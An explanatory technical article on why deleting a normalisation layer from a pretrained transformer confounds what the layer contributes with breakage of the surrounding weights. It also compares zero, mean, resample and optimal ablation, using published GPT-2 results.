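# Telling ablation effects from architectural breakage when a normalisation layer is removed from a pretrained model

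## What a normalisation layer computes and what it means to remove one

Researchers often find out what a component of a neural network does by disabling it and measuring how much worse the network performs. They call this ablation, and they usually treat the drop in performance as a measure of what the component contributed. That measure is unreliable for normalisation layers. A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of the vector's size, so that the next part of the network receives inputs of a steady magnitude. Without the layer, the remaining weights receive inputs at a scale that never occurred in training, and the network may fail badly for a reason that has little to do with what the layer contributed.

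### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation as a running sum. The model looks up a vector for each token, and every later layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running vector, called the residual stream, has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

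The layers that add to the stream come in blocks of two. An attention sublayer moves information between positions: it multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares queries with keys to get attention weights, and uses these to average the values. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both sublayers start by multiplying their input by learned matrices, so these are the weights most directly affected by the change in input when a normalisation layer is removed.

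After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns each token's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and researchers report the average over many positions. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured a loss of 3.10 for GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on held-out web text. That is a perplexity of about 22, the same as if the model were choosing evenly among 22 tokens. Giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would produce a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss of 20 does far worse than guessing because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

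Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already finished its main training, usually on much less data.

### The two formulas

Language models use two kinds of normalisation layer. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm. Transformers apply it to a single token's vector $x$ with $d$ entries:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2 + \varepsilon}$$

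Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ included to prevent division by zero. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors with $d$ entries each, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay fixed after training, but the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ anew for every token, during both training and inference.

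Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The number $r$ is the root mean square of the entries. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that LayerNorm worked because of the division, not the centring. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. LLaMA and several other large models use RMSNorm. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) calls the number that either layer divides by, $\sigma$ or $r$, the scale statistic.

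A normalisation layer's output depends on the direction of a token's vector but not on its length. For example, the squares of the entries in (3, −1, 1, 5) have a mean of 9, so the root mean square is 3, and RMSNorm with a gain of one returns (1, −0.33, 0.33, 1.67). Doubling the vector to (6, −2, 2, 10) also doubles the root mean square, to 6, so the output is the same. Ba and colleagues proved the general result for LayerNorm. Multiplying an input by a positive factor multiplies both $x-\mu$ and $\sigma$ by that factor, which cancels in the division, apart from the small effect of $\varepsilon$.

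### Where the layers sit

In a pre-norm transformer each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself passes by untouched. For one token's vector, leaving the other positions out of the notation, a block computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')).$$

A final normalisation layer sits between the last block and the unembedding, so GPT-2 Small, with two in each of its twelve blocks, has 25 in total. The original 2017 transformer and BERT instead used the post-norm arrangement, which normalises after the addition: $x' = \mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two arrangements at the start of training. It showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output, which is why post-norm models need a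 warm-up period with a very small learning rate, and that pre-norm models can do without one.

The effect of removing a single layer also depends on its placement. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out that in a pre-norm model no normalisation transforms the stream directly, whereas each post-norm layer transforms the whole accumulated vector. Deleting one layer inside a pre-norm block therefore changes one sublayer's input and affects the stream only through that sublayer's output, but deleting a post-norm layer changes the stream itself for everything downstream. However, the vectors in a pre-norm stream can grow exponentially from layer to layer, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), while *Peri-LN* (2025) describes the post-norm stream as mostly constant in size. A pre-norm layer may therefore have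 been dividing its input by a very large factor before it was deleted.

GPT-2 and most later language models are pre-norm. But some recent models use peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for the older post-norm arrangement.

### What folds into the neighbouring weights

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the scale statistic, multiplies by the gain and adds the bias. Only the division prevents us from removing the layer without changing the model's output. The other steps are linear or affine (linear plus a constant), so a neighbouring matrix can absorb them.

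The gain and bias go into the matrix that follows. Write $n$ for the centred and divided vector, and $W$ and $c$ for the weights and bias of the next linear step. Then

$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + c = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n + \big(W\beta + c\big),$$

so a new matrix $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ with a new bias $W\beta + c$ gives the same result from $n$ alone. Researchers call this folding, and the interpretability library TransformerLens offers it as an option.

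The mean goes the other way, into the weights that write to the stream. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, start from the fact that a pre-norm model normalises the stream every time before using it, so the mean of the stream's entries never affects anything. One can subtract it at the source. They recentre the embeddings, and replace each sublayer's output matrix $A$ and output bias $b$ with

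$$\hat{A} = A - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}A, \qquad \hat{b} = b - \mu(b)\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $\mu(b)$ the mean of the entries of $b$. Every vector added to the stream now has mean zero, so the stream does too, and for a vector with mean zero LayerNorm and RMSNorm coincide. Jiang and colleagues prove that the converted model is arithmetically equivalent to the original. For a trained pre-norm model, then, the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm makes no difference to the problem of removal: after folding, both come down to one division per token.

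The division by the scale statistic cannot be folded into adjacent weights. A linear map doubles its output when its input doubles, but the normalised output stays the same, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. Elhage and colleagues write that layer norm merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". For any one token the layer multiplies by a single number, but that number differs between tokens and depends on everything in the stream. Baroni and colleagues stress that this matters for decomposing a model, because each component that adds to the stream shifts the scale statistic, and through it the input of almost every component downstream.

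Batch normalisation, the older technique common in image networks, makes a useful contrast. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, compute the mean and variance of each activation over a batch of training examples. Once training ends they switch to fixed estimates for the whole training population, $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$, and the layer becomes

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

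Every coefficient here is a constant. The whole layer folds into its neighbours, and the network computes exactly what it computed before.

### Three interventions under one name

"Ablating the norm" can mean quite different experiments.

A researcher may leave the architecture alone and replace the layer's output during the forward pass with another vector, such as zeros, an average, or the layer's output on another input. In a pre-norm model this does much more than switch off normalisation, because the layer's output is its sublayer's only input. If the replacement is the same constant at every position, the MLP returns the same vector for every token. So does attention, because an average of identical values is that value whatever the weights. Replacing the final normalisation layer's output with a constant makes the model give the same prediction whatever the text. The rise in loss then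 measures how much the model needs the sublayer to respond to the text at all, which is reasonable to measure but isn't the contribution of normalisation.

Fixed-scale replacement is a much narrower change than deleting the layer, because it removes only the divisor's dependence on the token. The layer keeps its mean subtraction, gain and bias, but divides by a constant instead of each token's own scale statistic. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) took the constant from the average standard deviation over a handful of prompts. The resulting layer is affine, so it can be folded into adjacent weights.

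Identity replacement deletes the layer and passes its input through unchanged, which removes the mean subtraction, division, gain and bias together. If the researcher has already folded the mean subtraction, gain and bias into other weights, identity replacement is the same as fixed-scale replacement with a constant of one. It then differs from other fixed-scale replacements only in how well the constant matches the scale of the stream.

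The table applies each intervention to the vectors from the earlier example, for an RMSNorm layer with a gain of one.

| What the next weights receive | Token A: (3, −1, 1, 5) | Token B: (6, −2, 2, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact layer | (1, −0.33, 0.33, 1.67) | (1, −0.33, 0.33, 1.67) |
| Output overwritten with zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Scale fixed at 4.5, the average of 3 and 6 | (0.67, −0.22, 0.22, 1.11) | (1.33, −0.44, 0.44, 2.22) |
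| Layer deleted | (3, −1, 1, 5) | (6, −2, 2, 10) |

Holding the scale fixed leaves one vector a third too short and the other a third too long. Deleting the layer leaves them three and six times as long as they should be. Both changes also let the difference in length between A and B, which the intact layer removed, reach the next weights.

The literature's terms obscure these distinctions. Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* uses "remove" in its title, and the slides by Baroni, Khara and colleagues for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* use "removal" to mean freezing the standard deviation during fine-tuning. The code posted with Heimersheim's paper does delete the layers, replacing them with identity functions, but only when it loads a GPT-2 whose weights have already adapted to a fixed scale.

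### One rise in loss, two explanations

Suppose a researcher removes a normalisation layer by one of these routes and the loss rises sharply. Some of the increase may be a functional effect, caused by losing the computation the layer performed, and some may be breakage, caused by the remaining weights receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on. The experiment measures only the total increase, and a large increase is compatible with any mixture of the two.

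Removing a batch normalisation layer can cause damage that is entirely breakage. Suppose the layer divides an activation by 50 at inference. Deleting it without changing the next weights makes their input 50 times too large, and the network may well collapse. Dividing those weights by 50 restores every output exactly, because the layer only applied a constant that the neighbouring matrix can absorb. At the other extreme are toy models, mentioned by Heimersheim, in which LayerNorm is the only non-linearity. No choice of constants could replace the missing division in these models, so the damage would be at least partly functional.

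Trained language models lie somewhere between, and published results on GPT-2 Small show how much the measured effect of removing normalisation can depend on the procedure. When Heimersheim fixed the scale in all the layers at once, the loss either stopped being a valid number or stayed far above 20, and the model never recovered. When he fixed the layers one at a time and fine-tuned in between, the loss on web text ended at 3.000, about 0.03 above the 2.966 of a copy fine-tuned on the same schedule with its normalisation intact. Both procedures target the same architecture, one with no per-token division, so most of the collapse in the first must be breakage rather than a limit of that architecture.

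The small gap doesn't directly measure the functional effect either. Heimersheim fine-tuned on roughly 500 million tokens, enough that the other weights could have stopped relying on a wrong scale or learned a substitute for what the division did. The final loss would be low in both cases. It shows that a model of this size can do nearly as well without per-token division, but not how much the original weights depended on it.

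## Why deleting the layer breaks the weights around it

Replacing the layer with the identity gives the next weights a vector of a length they never received in training. If the researcher has already folded the mean subtraction, gain and bias into neighbouring weights, the intact layer only rescales its input, and its output is $n = x/\sigma$. After deletion the sublayer receives $x = \sigma n$, which has the same direction as $n$ but is $\sigma$ times as long.

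Without folding, deleting the layer also changes the vector's direction. The intact layer multiplies the $i$-th entry by $\gamma_i/\sigma$ (ignoring the mean and the bias), so deleting it makes that entry too large by a factor of $\sigma/\gamma_i$. With $\sigma = 4$ and gains of 0.5 and 2, the first entry is too large by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of 2.

The scale statistic can also be below one, most plausibly at the start of the network, where the residual stream contains only embeddings. Deleting the layer then makes the norm of the input vector too small. The rest of this account assumes a statistic above one, where the dramatic failures occur.

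### Attention scores grow by a product

An attention head scores token $j$ for token $i$ by taking the dot product of a query and a key. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the query and key matrices, $d_h$ for the length of the query, and biases ignored, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q n_i)\cdot(W_K n_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Deleting the normalisation layer replaces $n_i$ with $\sigma_i n_i$ and $n_j$ with $\sigma_j n_j$. Both factors come out of the dot product:

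$$s'_{ij} = \sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,s_{ij}.$$

A token with the vector (6, 2, −2, −6) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.47, since its squared entries average 20. If it attends to two tokens whose vectors have the same standard deviation, and the intact model scores them 1.0 and 0.5, softmax gives them attention weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Without the layer, the query and keys are each 4.47 times larger, so both scores grow by a factor of 4.47 × 4.47 = 20, to 20 and 10. Softmax depends only on the gap between scores, which has grown from 0.5 to 10, so the weights become about 0.99995 and 0.00005. Softmax has saturated, and a head that used to blend two tokens now copies almost entirely from one.

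Saturation preserves the order of the scores only when all the tokens have the same scale statistic, which they usually don't. The query's factor $\sigma_i$ multiplies all of that token's scores equally, but each score is also multiplied by the key's own $\sigma_j$. If the token scored 1.0 has a standard deviation of 4 and the token scored 0.5 has one of 10, the new scores are 17.9 and 22.4, and nearly all the attention goes to the token that used to rank second.

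Differences of this size occur in real models. Baroni and colleagues found that in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length of the vectors at other positions. These vectors have 1,024 entries, and the standard deviation of a vector with mean zero is its length divided by √1024 = 32. The first token's standard deviation is therefore about 112, and an ordinary token's is about 11. After deletion, scores between two ordinary tokens would grow roughly 130-fold, and an ordinary token's score for the first token would grow roughly 1,300-fold. The first token would then probably take all of the attention if that last score was positive, and none if it was negative.

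The head then averages the value vectors, each of which is also too long by a factor of its own token's $\sigma_j$. Wrong queries and keys can misdirect a head, but they can't inflate its output much, because attention weights always sum to one. Value vectors that are too long can inflate it, because nothing limits their size. This may be why Heimersheim found the value path more sensitive to a fixed scale than the query and key path, and treated the two separately when removing GPT-2's layers. Similarly, in some of their runs Baroni and colleagues could remove the normalisation in front of every MLP, or of every query and key, in all blocks at once, but the value path always needed fine-tuning steps between blocks.

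### The MLP and the residual stream

In the MLP, the first matrix is linear, so its output grows by $\sigma$ too, apart from the bias. GPT-2 then applies GELU, a function that is close to zero for large negative inputs and returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. Between about −3 and 3 it bends gradually from one behaviour to the other. Scaling the inputs up pushes many of them out of this curved region, and the outputs don't all change by the same factor:

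| Input to GELU | Output | Input after scaling by 4.47 | Output | Output changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 6.4 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | −2.24 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

The second matrix therefore combines the activations in the wrong proportions, and the MLP's output changes direction as well as length.

Biases make this worse, because they stay the same size while the weighted inputs grow. Consider a neuron with a bias of −3, which in the intact model responds only when its weighted input exceeds about 3. A token with a weighted input of 1 gives −2 after the bias is added, and GELU returns −0.05, so the neuron is effectively off. After deletion, the same token has a weighted input of 4.47, which gives 1.47 after the bias. GELU then returns 1.37, and the neuron is on. Across thousands of neurons, many will respond to tokens that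 used to leave them off.

LLaMA and many other recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the input together. Without the normalisation layer, both projections grow, so for an active neuron the product grows by roughly $\sigma^2$, which in the example is a factor of 20 instead of 4.47.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) includes a small experiment that shows how much oversized activations can harm a model that isn't retrained. The study searched large language models for a handful of neurons on which the whole model depends, then multiplied their activations by various constants. Multiplying seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by 5 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 1,296, although halving them raised it only to 6.09. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, multiplying three neurons by 5 raised perplexity only from 7.97 to 12.50. The study chose these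 neurons because they were critical, so ordinary neurons would matter far less, but deleting a normalisation layer rescales the inputs of every neuron in the sublayer at once.

The sublayer then adds its oversized output to the residual stream. If the other normalisation layers are still in place, the next one rescales the total to a standard length, but it can't restore the proportion between the sublayer's output and the earlier layers' contribution. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the sublayer normally adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. After normalisation, the earlier layers' contribution is 10/√(10² + 2²) = 0.98 times as long as the whole vector. If the added vector is 20 times too long, that falls to 10/√(10² + 40²) = 0.24. Every later layer receives the earlier content at about a quarter of its usual strength, mixed with a large vector that may point the wrong way.

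If all the normalisation layers are gone, nothing rescales the stream. In the intact model, the weights limit the length of a sublayer's output, however long the stream gets. Without normalisation, a longer stream produces a longer output, which makes the stream longer still. As a rough illustration, suppose every sublayer writes a vector three times as long as its input and at right angles to it. The stream then grows by a factor of √10 each time, and after GPT-2 Small's 24 sublayers it is $10^{12}$ times its original length. The largest number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is 65,504, so a run in that format would overflow well before the end, and the loss would no longer be a valid number. Gated MLPs would overflow sooner, because their output can grow with the square of the input.

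### The final layer is a different case

Only the unembedding matrix $W_U$ comes after the final normalisation layer, so deleting this layer can't corrupt any attention or MLP computation. With the mean subtraction, gain and bias folded as before, the deletion changes the logits from $W_U n$ to $\sigma W_U n$, multiplying every logit at that position by $\sigma$.

Deleting the final layer has the same effect as setting the temperature to $T = 1/\sigma$. The temperature is a number that users often divide the logits by before softmax to make a model's choices more or less varied. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a model that always outputs its top-ranked token would write the same text, but its probabilities become far too extreme.

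Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Multiplying the logits by 4.47 changes the probabilities to 0.989, 0.011 and about 0.0000015. If the original probabilities were accurate, so that the first token comes next 71% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.71 to 1.64. The model's best guess is right as often as before, and the whole increase comes from overconfidence at the positions where that guess is wrong.

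A larger scale statistic $\sigma$ can make the loss very large. If the correct token trails the top-ranked one by one logit, a $\sigma$ of 100 widens the gap to 100, and the loss at that position is at least 100. A researcher who saw only the average loss might conclude that the final layer held something indispensable, even though the ranking of tokens is unchanged. Dividing all the logits by a constant would repair much of the damage, but not all of it, because $\sigma$ differs between positions. The exact correction is to divide the logits at each position by that position's $\sigma$, as the deleted layer did.

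The comparison with temperature is limited in two ways. Folding the final layer's bias adds fixed offsets to the logits. These don't grow with $\sigma$, so tokens with close logits can swap ranks. If the researcher deletes the layer without first folding in the gain, the vector entering the unembedding changes direction, and the ranking can change substantially.

Kanavalau and colleagues also identify the final normalisation layer as the one that fixes the scale of the logits, but they studied models in training, where the weights can adapt to the layer's absence by making the logits larger. No published work seems to have measured the effect of deleting only that layer from a pretrained model without changing the weights.

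### Placement and depth

The residual stream in a pre-norm model tends to grow with depth, so deleting a late normalisation layer leaves its sublayer with a more oversized input than deleting an early one. But the error from an early deletion, though smaller at first, passes through almost the whole network. Which deletion does more damage depends on the model and can't be determined by arithmetic alone.

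Post-norm models behave differently because the deleted layer sat on the stream itself. The next sublayer and the skip path around it both receive a vector $\sigma$ times too long. If the sublayer's output also grew by exactly $\sigma$, the sum would keep its proportions and the next normalisation layer would undo the error. Softmax and GELU prevent the output from scaling exactly. Still, the stream it joins is also oversized, so the output doesn't outweigh the earlier content as it can in a pre-norm model. The scale statistic is also likely to be moderate, since a post-norm stream stays roughly constant in size. So there is no general reason to expect a single deletion at inference to hurt a post-norm model more than a pre-norm one.

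In post-norm models, deleting the layer also discards its learned gain and bias. These act directly on the stream, and a researcher can't simply fold them into the next matrix because the skip path also carries their effect. In BERT, a post-norm model, a few entries of the gain and bias are outliers. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that setting these to zero at the same positions in every layer had an unexpectedly large effect on performance, whereas disabling the corresponding weights in the embedding and linear layers made no significant difference. Setting a gain and bias to zero is harsher than deleting the layer, since it erases that entry of the output altogether. But some of the damage from deleting a post-norm layer could come from losing learned parameters rather than from the missing division.

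### Removing layers during training

The belief that post-norm models are more fragile than pre-norm models comes largely from training experiments. In *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, Zhang and He (2020) wanted to speed up BERT's training by skipping layers at random, but worried that dropping any layer would change the distribution of inputs to all the layers after it. They tested this by training a post-norm and a pre-norm version of BERT, keeping each layer with probability 0.5. Dropping layers made the post-norm model much worse, and its training diverged when they raised the learning rate. The pre-norm model's final validation loss was only slightly higher than without dropping.

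Zhang and He attributed the difference to the upper layers. Late in training, the upper layers of their pre-norm model changed the stream very little, which suggested that successive layers were refining the same estimate, so the next layer could still work if one was dropped. In the post-norm model, each layer's output still differed substantially from its input. Their practical method for dropping layers also corrected for scale. A layer that is present with probability $p$ during training is always present at inference, so Zhang and He multiplied its output by $1/p$ whenever it was active.

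These experiments removed whole sublayers along with their normalisation, and the weights were trained with the dropping from the start, so they provide little evidence about deleting a normalisation layer from a finished model. Two papers from 2026 come closer in one respect, because they removed layers from fully trained models. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, removing one of the first layers pushed perplexity above 10,000, and beyond the first layer the damage increased with depth. The pattern held for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct and Keel, the paper's own post-norm-style architecture. Among the early layers, removal hurt Keel more than a comparable pre-norm model. *SiameseNorm* (2026) proposes an architecture that normalises its main stream periodically, and removing single layers from it also raised the loss more than removing them from a pre-norm baseline.

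Both papers interpret the greater damage favourably, as evidence that pre-norm models leave many of their layers underused and that each layer in the new architecture contributes more. Zhang and He had seen post-norm models suffer more from missing layers and called it instability. The two interpretations needn't conflict, since removing a layer that contributes more also does more damage. But a rise in loss doesn't show whether the missing layer was useful or its absence merely disrupted the layers around it. This problem already arises when researchers remove whole layers, rather than only the normalisation.

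Sridhar, Sarah and Sundaresan (2022), in *TRIMBERT*, removed LayerNorms from BERT, which has one after attention and another after the MLP in each block. Training diverged when they removed all the LayerNorms after attention, but worked when they instead removed all those after the MLP. In the second case, the score for recognising duplicate questions rose from 87.45 to 90.88 and the score on a question-answering inference task rose from 90.01 to 90.37, while accuracy on classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 91.62 to 91.39. They suggested that the removed layers had been causing the model to overfit.

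Sridhar and colleagues trained every variant from scratch, so the weights never learned to work with the missing layers, and the breakage described here couldn't occur. Their result concerns which versions of BERT can be trained, so it doesn't establish that a pretrained BERT needs only the LayerNorms after attention. A pretrained BERT could still collapse if someone deleted the LayerNorms after its MLPs, because its weights learned with those layers in place.

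### The missing measurement

No published work seems to have cleanly measured a pretrained language model's loss after replacing a normalisation layer with the identity function, with no retraining or other changes.

The nearest result is in an appendix to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. Masking a few critical neurons, which means setting their activations to zero, made the models in that study produce gibberish. To rule out normalisation as the cause, the study repeated the masking on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the normalisation removed one layer at a time. The model still collapsed, with perplexity between about 67,000 and 3.8 million depending on the layer, compared with 17.9 for the untouched model. But because the critical neurons were masked in every run, and masking them is enough to make a model collapse, these figures don't show how much damage, if any, came from deleting the normalisation.

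Heimersheim reports in a footnote that GPT-2 "absolutely does not work" with all its scales fixed and no fine-tuning. He gives no loss for that condition, but plain deletion would probably do even worse, except where the scale statistic is close to one.

By contrast, the fine-tuned GPT-2 in Apollo Research's *Model Card for gpt2_noLN* can run with identity functions in place of its normalisation layers because its weights had already adapted to a fixed scale.

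## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

In most ablation studies, researchers overwrite the output of an attention head or an MLP instead of deleting a layer. Even then, the damage they measure depends heavily on the replacement vector.

### What each method puts in

$A(x)$ is a component's output on input $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's prediction on $x$ when a researcher overwrites that output with the vector $a$. The four common methods differ only in their choice of $a$. In the table, $X'$ is an input drawn at random, independently of $x$, from a set the researcher chooses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set.

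| Method | Replacement $a$ | Keeps the component's average output? | Keeps what is specific to this input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No | No |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Yes | No |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | Yes, as part of the new value | No, and adds what is specific to another input |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss | Only if that happens to be the best constant | No |

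The last two columns split each output into two parts, $A(x) = \bar A + (A(x) - \bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the average over the set. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the second. The constant part, $\bar A$, depends on the set. If every prompt in the set calls for a person's name, then most of what the component does to make names more likely is in $\bar A$, and mean ablation leaves it in place.

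A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half, and the model adds this number directly to its answer. We measure the damage as the squared change in the answer.

- Zero ablation shifts the answer by 9 or 11, so the average damage is (81 + 121)/2 = 101.
- Mean ablation puts in 10, which is always wrong by 1, so the damage is 1.
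- Resample ablation puts in the right number half the time and is wrong by 2 otherwise, so the damage is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

If the output has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the damage is $m^2 + v$ for zero ablation, $v$ for mean ablation and $2v$ for resample ablation. Only $v$ reflects how the component's output changes from one input to the next. Zero ablation adds $m^2$ because it also removes the mean, which a constant elsewhere in the model could replace. Resample ablation counts the variance twice because it removes the right value and inserts a wrong one.

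The mean is the best constant in this example. Li and Janson (2024) show in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that this holds whenever the rest of the model is linear in the component's output and the loss is a squared distance, but neither condition holds in a transformer.

Mean and resample ablation can have quite different effects when later steps are non-linear. Resample ablation averages the effects of many substituted values, whereas mean ablation gives the effect of their average. Suppose a component outputs 2 or 10 equally often, and the next neuron subtracts 6 and returns the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. In the intact model, the neuron returns 0 on half of the inputs and 4 on the rest. Resampling preserves those frequencies, but the neuron's output no longer depends on the input. Mean ablation feeds the neuron a 6 every time, so it always returns 0.

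### Deleted information and spoofing

Li and Janson argue that a researcher who ablates a component usually wants to know how well the model could have performed without it. They measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the ablated model's probabilities match the intact model's and grows as they move apart. Unlike this divergence, the loss on the actual next token can fall by accident after an ablation.

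They distinguish two ways in which overwriting an output can cause damage. The first is deletion, which removes any information about the input that the original value contained and later computation needed. The second, which they call spoofing, comes from the replacement value. It can contain false information, so that the model responds as it would to a different input. It can also conflict with information from the rest of the network, so that the model computes something it never computed for any training input.

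Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without the component's information, the sensible prediction would be 50% for each label, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component provides no information about the true input in either case, so the whole difference in loss is due to spoofing.

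Deletion corresponds closely to a functional effect. Spoofing is broader than breakage because it includes values of a kind the downstream weights received in training but that belong to another input. Li and Janson also doubt that "outside the training distribution" is a useful test for internal components. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that any neuron's value can nearly be worked out from the others, so changing one almost always produces a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson care only whether the new combination misleads later computation, so a strange value that has the same downstream effect as the original does no harm.

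Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the replacement without regard to the current input. Li and Janson call any such method a total ablation, since it removes all the information that the component provided. Because the deletion is complete in every case, they reason, any difference in damage between two total ablations must come from spoofing. They therefore propose the replacement that does the least damage:

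$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X,a)\big)\big].$$

No total ablation can do less damage than optimal ablation. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is the average of the damage those constants do, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. There is no closed-form expression for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed.

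Some spoofing may remain, because if a component always gives strong, exact information about the input, any constant that replaces it will convey wrong information to some degree. Li and Janson also acknowledge that an optimised constant could activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task.

### How much the choice matters in GPT-2 Small

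Li and Janson compared the methods on a standard test of GPT-2 Small, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The correct answer is "John", the indirect object. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately. For mean ablation, they computed a separate average at each token position from 20,000 samples. Optimal ablation also used separate constants for different positions. They initialised these constants at the means, so the comparison directly tested how much a constant can improve on the mean.

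They also included counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's output from the same sentence with different names. This removes information about the names but keeps most other information about the sentence, so it isn't a total ablation. It rarely inserts a value that conflicts with the rest of the network, and Li and Janson considered it possibly the best of the earlier measures when researchers can construct suitable sentence pairs.

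| Method | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable without giving the model any information about the input, compared with about 82% for resampling and 67% for mean ablation. The methods also differed in which components they ranked as important. Optimal ablation's ranking was closest to that of counterfactual ablation, while zero ablation's was quite different. This agreement supports optimal ablation only to the extent that one already trusts counterfactual ablation.

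In their slides for the paper, Li and Janson also argue that if deletion caused most of the damage, counterfactual ablation should do less harm than optimal ablation, because it removes less information. Instead, it did more harm. The definition of optimal ablation doesn't guarantee this result, because the proof covers only total ablations.

The gap was also large when Li and Janson ablated many parts of the model at once. A circuit is a subset of the connections between components that is meant to be enough for a task, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of about 1,000 of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the rest of the model did 62% less damage with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% less than with resampling.

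These experiments tested heads and MLPs on a narrow task, so the percentages may not carry over to other components. But they show that the replacement value can cause most of the measured damage even when the architecture is unchanged.

### The case for resampling

Other researchers reject constants and prefer to resample, partly because a constant, whether zero or the mean, can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. For example, if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their mean is near the centre, where no output falls.

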